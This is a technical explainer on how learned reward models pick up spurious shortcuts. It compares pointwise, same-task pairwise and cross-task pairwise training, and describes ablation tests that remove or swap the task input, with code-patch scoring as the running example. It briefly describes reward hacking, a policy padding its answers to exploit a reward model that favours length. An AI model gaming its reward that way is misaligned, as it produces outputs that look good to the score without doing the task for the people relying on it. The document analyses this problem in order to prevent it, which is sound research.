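# Spurious correlations in learned reward models: when task context helps and when it hurts generalisation

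## What a reward model reads and what it learns from

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts that system to produce higher-scoring outputs. The score replaces a person's judgement, or a test too slow or expensive to run millions of times. Researchers introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback for games and robots in 2017, and by 2020 they had applied it to written summaries. Gehrmann (2025) traces that history in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* and treats reward models as closely related to the learned metrics that grade machine translation.

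Gehrmann notes that reward models play a less central part in tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can compare the answer with the known result. People have to judge whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, because a program can't check it against a known result. But they can't make judgements as fast as reinforcement learning needs them, so developers collect a limited number and train a network to predict the rest.

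### From labels to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe in three steps: tune a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on preference data, and optimise the language model against the reward model. Most of the decisions that matter here are made in the second step. The builder gathers a set of tasks and samples several outputs for each, often from several models. People or automatic tests label the outputs, and training fits the reward model to the labels. Reinforcement learning then optimises a *policy*, the system that produces outputs. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This last step does not require any labelling, so the policy is optimised towards whatever the reward model learned from the earlier labels, right or wrong.

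The *output* is what the reward model should judge, such as an answer, a code change or a robot's movement. The *task context* is whatever else the reward model reads, such as the prompt or the question. With $x$ for the context and $y$ for the output, the reward model is a function $r(x, y)$ that returns one number. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a language model reads the context and output together and condenses them into a single list of numbers, its last hidden state. A final layer multiplies that list by learned weights to give the score. Because the list mixes context and output, nothing in the arithmetic forces the score to reflect how well $y$ answers $x$, and it could depend on $x$ alone or $y$ alone.

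Labels come in two forms. A *pointwise label* is a verdict on a single output, either pass or fail or a rating from 0 to 4. A *pairwise label* records only that one of two outputs is better, usually for the same task.

For pass/fail labels the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is binary cross-entropy. The sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability $p = \sigma(r(x,y))$ that the output passes. With $z = 1$ for a pass and $z = 0$ for a fail, the loss on one example is

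$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\left[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\right].$$

If the network predicts $p = 0.9$, the loss is 0.11 when the output passes and 2.30 when it fails, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Pairwise labels usually go with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that the preferred output $y_w$ beats the rejected output $y_l$ as

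$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Scores of 2 for the preferred output and 1 for the rejected one imply a 73 percent chance of the right verdict and a loss of 0.31; the same scores the wrong way round give a loss of 1.31. Scores of 12 and 11 would do exactly as well as 2 and 1. Anything that the task adds equally to both scores therefore drops out, whereas under binary cross-entropy a good guess at how hard the task is can lower the loss by itself.

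### A scorer for code changes

In software repair, the builder of a reward model can easily include or leave out the task context. Each task in *SWE-World* (2026), which replaces the usual test environment with learned models, consists of a snapshot of the code repository and an issue description, a written report of a problem that serves as task context. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, produces a patch as its output, a set of line-by-line changes to the code.

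Tests can check a code patch exactly, up to a point. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an evaluator applies the patch to the original code and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, and pass-to-pass tests check that features that already worked still do. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature gets the same reward as an empty patch.

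According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), running the tests gives the most faithful reward for software tasks, but testing whole repositories takes so many resources that developers are pushed towards less demanding proxies. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) also point out in *SWE-RM* that tests from real GitHub repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, and that a pass or fail result cannot show when one failed attempt came closer to succeeding than another.

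Shum and colleagues' alternative is a reward model that takes the agent's whole run as input and predicts a single word, YES or NO, for whether the run resolved the issue. The score, from 0 to 1, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. They labelled each training run using test results, so the labels are pointwise, and trained the model with a cross-entropy loss on that one word.

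Someone building a simpler scorer, which judges only the finished patch, has to decide whether to include the issue text as well. With the issue text, the scorer can check whether the patch addresses the reported problem. But it can also learn that agents in the training data nearly always resolved one-line typo reports, and give any patch for such an issue a high score, whatever the patch contains. Leaving out the issue text prevents this, but then the scorer has to infer the patch's purpose from the code.

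### Shortcuts, shift and transfer

A *spurious correlation*, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes an output good. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. A benchmark drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same correlation, so it cannot expose the shortcut.

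A study of chest X-rays shows how this happens. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

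The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The extra performance came from comparing patients across hospitals, which requires no medical knowledge. A rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the image scored 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each of the two, helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

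At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.815, well below 0.931 but no worse than the results within each hospital. This alone does not show that the shortcut did harm. Zech and colleagues tested this more directly with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a pneumonia rate of 5 percent at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data there included only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four unbalanced training sets showed the same pattern.

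*Distribution shift* is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Transfer* is how accurate its judgements remain despite that difference. Hong and colleagues distinguish four situations for reward models, according to whether the prompts are new and whether the models that wrote the responses are new. For example, a code scorer might be given issues from an unfamiliar project, patches from an unfamiliar agent, both or neither.

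Reinforcement learning produces unfamiliar outputs by itself, because every update changes what the policy writes. It also favours outputs that the reward model overrates. If raters happened to prefer longer answers, the policy can raise its score by padding its answers. Deng and Yang (2024) draw this link between spurious correlations and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) in a blog post.

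A scorer that is good at picking the best of several attempts can still fail as a reward in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that were almost equally useful for picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percent. When used as rewards, one led to smooth improvement, while the other caused training to collapse. They attribute the difference to how well each scorer separated successful from failed runs overall, and to how closely its scores matched the real chance of success.

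### Why more information might hurt

Leaving out the issue text seems irrational under decision theory. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 holds that evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility if obtaining it takes no resources. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this theorem a cornerstone of the field, and *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves a version for decision problems in general under the title "More information always helps". The intuition is that an agent can always ignore useless evidence, so extra evidence adds options and removes none. An ideal scorer that reads the issue should therefore do at least as well as one that does not.

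The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's choice does not affect which state of the world obtains. A trained network differs from Good's agent in a more basic way, because training averages over the examples in the dataset, while the agent averages over its own beliefs, which can include the suspicion that a pattern will not hold in the next hospital or software project. If easy-sounding issues are correlated with passing patches in the dataset, using that pattern lowers the loss, and neither loss function includes a penalty for the chance that the pattern will later stop holding.

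de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, met the same puzzle in networks that learn to copy an expert's actions. They illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recorded drives very well and fails on the road. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to attend to the pedestrian. Nor is the confusion peculiar to copying: the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports work that found it in reward functions learned from pairwise preferences, in three robot tasks, even when the preferences were plentiful.

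None of this settles how much information a reward model should get, because language reward models fail in two opposite ways. Some base their scores heavily on the task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that Bradley-Terry training does not penalise a reward model for adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt. To measure the effect of such bonuses, they subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score from the scores of six open reward models, then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of responses across all prompts. Depending on the model, the subtraction replaced 23 to 50 percent of the responses selected by the raw scores.

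That is a warning sign but not proof of harm, because a bonus shared by every answer to a prompt doesn't change how those answers rank. Some of the bonus is also useful. In HelpSteer, the dataset the responses came from, about a quarter of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. For all six reward models, the responses selected after the subtraction were less helpful than those selected by raw score.

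Reward models can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the task. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality (2025)* deleted parts of the input to reward models that grade step-by-step solutions and measured how much the score changed. Deleting the whole question generally changed the score less than cutting steps from the solution. Solutions often repeat enough of the question for a reader to reconstruct it, so this result may overstate how much the models ignore the question. Still, a model that gives nearly the same score without the question is poorly equipped to detect a sound solution to the wrong problem.

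In the code example, a scorer that relies on the issue text may pass a bad patch because the bug sounds easy to fix. A scorer that ignores the issue may pass a tidy patch that fixes a different bug from the one reported. Withholding the issue prevents the first mistake but makes the second more likely.

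## Which shortcuts the labels allow

Training favours a shortcut only when it lowers the loss, and that depends on which outputs the model has to tell apart. With pass/fail labels, a code scorer has to separate good patches from bad ones across the whole dataset. Some issues are much easier than others, so estimating difficulty from the issue text can lower the loss. With pairwise labels, the scorer usually has to separate two patches for the same issue, and the estimate doesn't help. The same test results can therefore produce a scorer that uses this shortcut or one that gained nothing from it in training, depending on how the builder arranges them.

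### Guessing the difficulty pays under pointwise labels

Let $z$ be the pass/fail label, as before, and let $p_x$ be the pass rate of task $x$, the share of its outputs that pass. The variance of the labels splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = \operatorname{Var}(p_x) + \mathbb{E}\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right].$$

The variance in the labels has two parts, variance between tasks and variance within tasks. A model could explain all the variance between tasks without using the outputs. Only the variance within tasks relates to whether one output is better than another for the same task.

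Suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 90 percent and the other half 10 percent. Half of all outputs pass, so the total variance of the pass/fail labels is 0.25. Each task's pass rate differs from the average by 0.4, so the variance between tasks is 0.16 and the remaining 0.09 is within tasks. A model that uses only the task can therefore explain 64 percent of the variance. If it predicts a pass on every easy task and a fail on every hard one, it is right 90 percent of the time.

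Its AUC is also 0.90. A randomly chosen passing patch comes from an easy task 90 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen failing patch comes from a hard task 90 percent of the time, so the model ranks 81 percent of such pairs correctly. In another 18 percent, both patches come from equally difficult tasks and their scores tie, which counts as half. Cross-entropy falls from 0.693, the loss for predicting 50 percent every time, to 0.325. Judging the patches perfectly would remove only the remaining 0.325, so a model that never reads a patch can achieve more than half of the possible improvement.

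Yet the model can't do the job. It gives every output for a task the same score, so its AUC within any task is 0.5. Best-of-N selection, which samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, becomes a random pick and succeeds half the time. With eight outputs to choose from, a perfect scorer would succeed about 78 percent of the time. (Reinforcement learning that compares outputs for the same task gets nothing from such a score either.)

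Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use a two-question version of this example to warn against pooled figures. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general rule:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pass-fail pairs in which both outputs belong to the same task, and it is usually tiny. With 100 tasks and ten outputs for each, split as in the example, only 900 of the 250,000 pass-fail pairs come from the same task. If the useless scorer learned to rank all 900 correctly and changed in no other way, its pooled AUC would rise from 0.900 to 0.902, which a builder would hardly notice. With one output per task, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUC does not measure ranking within tasks at all.

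This mismatch between training and use goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Its method samples 100 solutions to each problem, labels each one correct or incorrect, and trains a verifier to predict the probability that a solution is correct. At test time the verifier picks the best of 100 solutions to the same problem, so it never has to compare solutions to different problems, even though getting those comparisons right lowers its training loss.

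Few datasets are as lopsided as the 90/10 example. In HelpSteer, differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. The builder has some control over this share through the choice of tasks. Almost none of the variance is between tasks when the agent solves each one about half the time, and all of it is when the agent either always or never solves a given task.

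### How the task gives its difficulty away

The shortcut works only if the model can predict the pass rate from its input, which seems fairly easy for code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trains a linear probe (a simple classifier) on a language model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether its first attempt will pass. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881 on new tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

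The signal carries over between datasets. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained question-only probes on trivia, and the probes still predicted success on quite different knowledge questions. A model can also read the signal without access to the model that will write the answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two large language models to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly. Llama 3 70B's predictions about itself were right 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B's predictions about Llama were right 78.2 percent of the time. A reward model built on an ordinary language model can presumably pick up the same cues.

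Wording can also reveal where a task came from, because projects use different issue templates and vocabulary. The source is informative because benchmarks differ in difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts whether a given system will solve a given task from the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Assigning every task the same difficulty gives an AUC of 0.715, which is above chance because some systems are better than others. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gives 0.806, and using difficulties estimated from the results gives 0.937, the ceiling. Knowing only a task's source therefore closes about 40 percent of the gap between 0.715 and the ceiling.

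Faulty labels also create shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes datasets that list only one of several correct answers, for example only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli. The other correct answers are then labelled as errors, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question tend to have these false labels. Over-specific tests, which Shum and colleagues found in software repositories, could create a similar shortcut for a code scorer. If one project's tests reject most valid patches, the scorer can lower its loss by giving every patch for that project a lower score.

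### Evidence that pointwise scorers learn difficulty

There are few measurements on reward models themselves. Most of the evidence comes from similar models, and the most similar are the correctness predictors of Xiao and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 8B to answer yes or no to whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered an exam question correctly, much as Shum and colleagues trained their code scorer. The version that saw the question and the full response had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.810 for one that saw only the question and the chosen answer letter, and 0.735 for one that saw only the question. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the records of eight language models instead of one, the three figures were 0.890, 0.852 and 0.781.

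A predictor that sees only the question thus gets about two thirds of the way from chance to the full result, or a little further. This is how much the shortcut could help, but the full predictor may still have reached 0.857 mostly by reading the response.

The same experiments give some hope for transfer, because a predictor trained on eight models' exam answers ranked trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia (pooled AUC of 0.896 against 0.895). Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual success rates, was worse, with an average error of 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating on 5 percent of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. However, because the AUCs are pooled, a difficulty signal that carried over from exams to trivia would produce similar scores.

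Comparing AUC across tasks with AUC within tasks is more revealing. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 solutions per question from each of four language models. They trained linear probes on pass/fail labels to predict, about 15 percent of the way into a solution, whether the final answer would be right. Across questions, the average AUC was 0.68 on grade-school arithmetic, 0.66 on harder mathematics and 0.72 on logic puzzles. Among solutions to the same question, it fell to 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52. AUC barely changed in only one of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, where it went from 0.63 to 0.62.

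Bulut found an even larger gap. He rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens (word fragments) of a solution. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to test. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average state, detected a real signal by the 32nd token, but its within-problem AUC was only 0.556.

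He also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness. For 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, he predicted whether each attempt succeeded from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without using the text of the problem or the solution. The AUC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in papers on correctness probes. A reward model doesn't have these success rates, but it may be able to estimate difficulty fairly well from the text. On a test set of only 17 problems, a baseline that used the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, simple counts from the problem text and the name of the model reached an AUC of 0.83.

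Question difficulty can affect a score even without labels. Zhou and colleagues studied a language model's certainty, computed from its next-token probabilities. One measure had an AUC of 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions and 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. Pooling all the pairs gave 0.799, because almost all of them compared answers to different questions. Part of the gap seems to come from questions that a model always or never got right. In a related comparison, leaving these out reduced the advantage of ranking questions over ranking answers from 0.125 to 0.051, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

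Pointwise labels let a model lower its training loss by relying on context alone, but they don't guarantee that it will learn this shortcut. A verifier that trusted answers to easy problems would accept more of the correct answers to them and more of the wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as verifiers and found that they accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, but that their rate of rejecting wrong answers had no consistent relation to difficulty. This looks more like trouble following hard solutions than a context-only shortcut. The reward models whose scores hardly changed when researchers deleted the question don't appear to use the shortcut either, although they estimate correctness, a target that usually comes with pointwise labels.

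*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) offers a weaker counterexample. Its method estimates confidence from a model's record on earlier tasks, and it still ranked attempts much better than chance among questions of equal difficulty. But questions counted as equally difficult if the same fraction of three other models solved them. The paper attributes the method's advantage to information about how hard a question is for this particular model, which a predictor could get from the task without judging the attempt.

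### Pairs from the same task cancel it

Any score can be split into a part that depends only on the task and a remainder:

$$r(x,y) = b(x) + q(x,y),$$

where $b(x)$ is the average score of the outputs for task $x$. When both outputs answer the same task, $b(x)$ drops out of the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(q(x,y_w) - q(x,y_l)\big).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this cancellation as a formal proposition. In the 90/10 example, a scorer that uses only the task gives both outputs the same score, so it predicts a 50 percent chance for each and has a loss of 0.693 on every pair. A scorer with no information has the same loss, so the task information that cut the pointwise loss by more than half doesn't help on pairs.

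Although $b(x)$ cancels, training can leave it at any value, which is how the prompt-level bonuses that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured can arise.

Using only same-task pairs also leaves some data unused, because each pair needs a passing and a failing output for the same task. In the 90/10 example, 66 percent of tasks would supply no pairs if the builder sampled only four outputs for each. Tasks of medium difficulty dominate the remaining pairs, because ten outputs split evenly make 25 pairs, while ten split nine to one make nine. The builder can correct this imbalance by weighting the pairs, but can't recover the tasks that supplied no pairs.

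The algebra is clearer than the evidence that changing the loss makes a better scorer. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), which trains a code verifier with both losses, suggests that the pairwise loss should be easier to optimise because the verifier only has to get the relative order right. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) has the nearest test in process reward models, which grade a solution step by step. It argues that cross-entropy needlessly trains the model to fit the overall level of the two scores in a pair. Training on pairs reduced the share of wrong steps that the model accepted from 67.26 to 61.75 percent. The model still accepted most wrong steps, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from ignoring difficulty.

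He et al. report bigger gains. They trained a scorer on same-question pairs and had it choose one of 32 solutions. On Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to logic puzzles, it chose a correct one 92.0 percent of the time, against 77.3 percent for a pointwise probe. But the probe read the solution a quarter of the way through, while the scorer read it near the end. A pointwise probe placed just before the answer matched the scorer on the same model's solutions to mathematics problems, at 46.6 percent each. On Qwen3 4B's solutions to grade-school arithmetic, the late probe reached 58.7 percent, against 80.7 percent for the scorer. Evidently the results depended both on the loss and on whether the scorer read a part of the output that contained the relevant information.

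Earlier comparisons are equally mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which pairwise training beat pointwise training on mathematical reasoning and on ordering speech recordings by quality. It also cites the 2017 experiments on Atari games, in which neither method was consistently better.

### What survives the pairing

A reward model can still learn shortcuts that depend only on the output. If the score includes a bonus for length, the longer of two patches for the same issue gets a larger bonus, and the difference remains in the loss. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted such patterns in training data. In one dataset, only the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date; in another, the correct solutions to arithmetic problems always used certain common words. They planted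 each pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of the examples and tested the trained models on broader data.

They trained language models directly, without a separate reward model, but one of their three methods, direct preference optimisation, applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the language model. Training on pairs did not give protection across all tasks. On questions about a document, with planted words or dates, the two preference-based methods scored roughly 0.30 to 0.34, while plain imitation of the preferred answers scored 0.40 to 0.48. On arithmetic, the preference-based methods did better. With the heavier dose, accuracy fell sharply for some patterns but stayed level or even rose for others.

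Interaction shortcuts, in which the wording of an issue affects which patch features earn credit, also remain possible with same-task pairs. Suppose that passing patches mostly add a check for a missing value when the issue includes a pasted error message, and are mostly long when the issue asks for a new feature. Under pass/fail labels, the error message could serve as a context-only shortcut, because bugs reported with one tend to be easy. Same-task pairs remove that shortcut, but a scorer can still learn to give credit for added checks after an error message and for length after a feature request. Two patches for the same issue can differ in both respects, so neither bonus cancels.

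A shortcut that depends on both the issue and the patch is hard to rule out, because whether the patch fixes the reported bug also depends on both. The loss can't separate the shortcut from good judgement if the two agree on the training data. Sharing one network across all tasks adds to the problem. Hong and colleagues describe the standard reward model as a separate Bradley-Terry model for every prompt, merged into a single set of weights. Merging allows the model to judge patches for issues it has never seen, but it also spreads a shortcut learned on one group of issues to others that are only worded similarly.

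### Pairs across tasks bring difficulty back

A builder who starts from scores or pass/fail results can pair any two outputs, including outputs for different tasks. The difference between their scores is then

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) = b(x_1) - b(x_2) + q(x_1,y_1) - q(x_2,y_2),$$

and the task part no longer cancels. In the 90/10 example, suppose the builder pairs random passes with random fails from the whole dataset. A scorer that reads only the task can now bring the loss down from 0.693 to 0.179. Its AUC is still 0.5 within each task. Changing the loss function therefore achieves nothing here unless the builder also restricts which outputs can meet in a pair.

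There is still a serious argument for pairing across tasks. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under fairly broad assumptions, cross-prompt comparisons improve annotation quality, because outputs for different prompts tend to differ more in value and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. The theorem concerns label accuracy. In a code dataset, much of the extra difference would come from task difficulty, so the labels could become more accurate while teaching the scorer less about patches. Cross-task pairs make more sense when scores must be comparable between tasks, for instance to decide which of many finished patches a person should check first. Same-task pairs are the safer default for choosing among patches for one issue.

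The table lists the shortcuts that each type of label allows. The second column gives the lowest loss that a scorer given only the task can reach in the 90/10 example, where a scorer with no information has a loss of 0.693.

| Type of label | Lowest loss from the task alone | Context-only shortcut | Output-only shortcut | Interaction shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.325 | Possible whenever pass rates differ between tasks | Possible | Possible |
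| Pairwise, same task | 0.693 | No gain, because $b(x)$ cancels | Possible if the two outputs differ in the feature | Possible if the two outputs differ in the feature that the wording selects |
| Pairwise, across tasks | 0.179 | Possible whenever pass rates differ between tasks | Possible | Possible |

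## Measuring what a reward model relies on

The labels determine which shortcuts help in training, but a trained network doesn't always use them. To find out which ones it uses, a builder can run an input ablation, which means changing one part of the input and measuring how the score changes. For the code scorer, the builder first trains one baseline on the issue alone and another on the patch alone. The builder then runs separate tests on the finished scorer, removing the issue, replacing it with another, changing one detail of it, or rewording it, and leaves the patch unchanged each time. At each step, it matters whether accuracy is measured by comparing patches for the same issue or patches from the whole dataset.

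### Baselines that see half the input

These baselines come from two older fields. In natural-language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, the classifier was right 67 percent of the time, against 34 percent for always guessing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had developed habits, such as contradicting a photo caption by saying that someone was asleep. The best of three published systems scored 93.4 percent on the test examples that the classifier got right and 72.7 percent on those it got wrong.

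In visual question answering, the equivalent baseline answers a question about a picture from the question alone. Gururangan and colleagues cite three papers from 2016 and 2017 that found leading systems exploited biases in the data. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the hypothesis-only test to ten inference datasets and proposed that future dataset reports include it.

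*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers shown only the hypothesis also did well on examples written by language models, so those hypotheses still contained clues to the label. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples did much better on another's than on the human-written examples in SNLI. A reward model trained on machine-written outputs could therefore learn a shortcut based only on the output that works across several language models but fails on human writing.

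The two baselines for a reward model need different measures. A context-only baseline gives every output for a task the same score, so only its accuracy pooled across tasks is informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used such a baseline to select the top 30 percent of HelpSteer responses. Across six reward models, this achieved about 40 to 78 percent of the improvement over random selection that the full scores achieved. An output-only baseline can also rank outputs within a task. Ranking them well doesn't prove a shortcut, because some faults, such as a patch that doesn't compile, are visible without reading the issue.

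Both baselines test the data and don't show what the finished reward model relies on. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on half the input is a different model, and that its success shows only that a shortcut was available. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models on examples that such a baseline got right, after editing the context to change the correct answer. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even though the other half of the input pointed strongly to the old answer.

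A partial-input baseline that performs poorly can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) found easy patterns that appear only in the full input. In one group of SNLI examples, the premise mentions a camera, the hypothesis says that a child is crying, and the label is "contradiction", presumably because children in photo captions smile at cameras. Other hypotheses about crying boys are true, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label. An interaction shortcut like this can exist even when both partial-input baselines perform at chance.

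### Removing the task

The simplest test of the finished reward model is to delete the task and see how the scores change. Elazar and colleagues warn that the result is ambiguous, because an input without a task is unfamiliar to the model, and that alone may make it behave oddly. Even small format changes can affect the scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out only the marker that ends the input, four of the five reward models that use one distinguished a response's own prompt from a wrong one much less clearly.

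*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* applied this test and several harsher ones to four reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. Two are from Skywork, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two are from the RLHFlow project, with 8 billion each. Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math.

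The paper first compares the smallest model's scores on complete inputs and on inputs with parts deleted, using 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question had little effect on the scores. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed them more than deleting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. The ranking of solutions to the same question also changed least when only the question was deleted.

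The next test checked whether the reward models could still pick good solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the four benchmarks other than GaoKao.

| Reward model | Solver alone | Full input | Question removed | Another question swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
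| RLHFlow 8B, scores whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RLHFlow 8B, scores steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question seems to have little effect on the Skywork models, but their gains were small to begin with. The smaller one added 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 without it. Differences of this size are noisy. On MATH500, for example, removing the question raised its best-of-8 result from 84.6 to 86.4. The RLHFlow results are more informative because the weaker solver left more room for improvement. There, removing the question reduced the gain by 29 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other. So the question helps these models, though less than one would expect for a grader.

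Removing the task can also show whether a bonus shared by all responses to a prompt comes from the prompt or from the responses themselves. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined six reward models' scores for responses from HelpSteer2. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in these scores, compared with roughly none of the variation in human ratings. When they replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", the figure was still 44 to 59 percent. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so a reward model can give them similar scores without seeing the prompt. Withholding the context would not remove this effect, even though it looks like a context-only shortcut in pooled figures.

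The useful part of the bonus depended on the prompts. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

### Swapping in another task

A swapped task avoids the problem of the empty input, because the model still receives an ordinary task. To test models this way, Elazar and colleagues take an example in which the model predicts some relation between the two parts of the input, replace one part with the same part of a random example, and count how often the prediction changes. They checked 50 swapped pairs per dataset by hand and found that the prediction should have changed in 92 to 100 percent of them.

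Across ten datasets, models didn't always rely on the clues that a partial-input baseline could exploit. Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal whether they did. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate on the test data but less attentive to the swapped part of the input.

In the mathematics experiments, swapping the question for a different one reduced accuracy more than deleting it. With the RLHFlow models, best-of-8 accuracy fell below that of the solver alone. This rules out the simplest explanation of the deletion results, that the models' scores don't depend on the question. The fall is also consistent with good grading. A perfect grader would reject all eight solutions, because none of them answers the new question, and would then have to choose at random, which is roughly what happened. The small Skywork model looks more suspect, since it kept nearly half of its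 small benefit when given the wrong question.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* concludes that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. The earlier explanation, that solutions restate much of the question, fits the results about as well. A grader that reconstructed the problem from the solution would do nearly as well without the question, but would still do worse when given the wrong question.

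The paper's experiments can't distinguish a grader that infers the question from the solution from one that checks only whether the solution is coherent, but two further tests could. The first removes any restatement of the question from the solutions before removing the question itself. A sharp drop in accuracy would show that the grader had been relying on the restatements. The second scores coherent solutions to a misread version of the question. A grader that checks only for coherence would accept them even when given the real question. Code patches seldom restate the issue they address, but an agent's full run may quote it, so removing the issue is a cleaner test of a scorer that reads only the patch than of one that reads the whole run.

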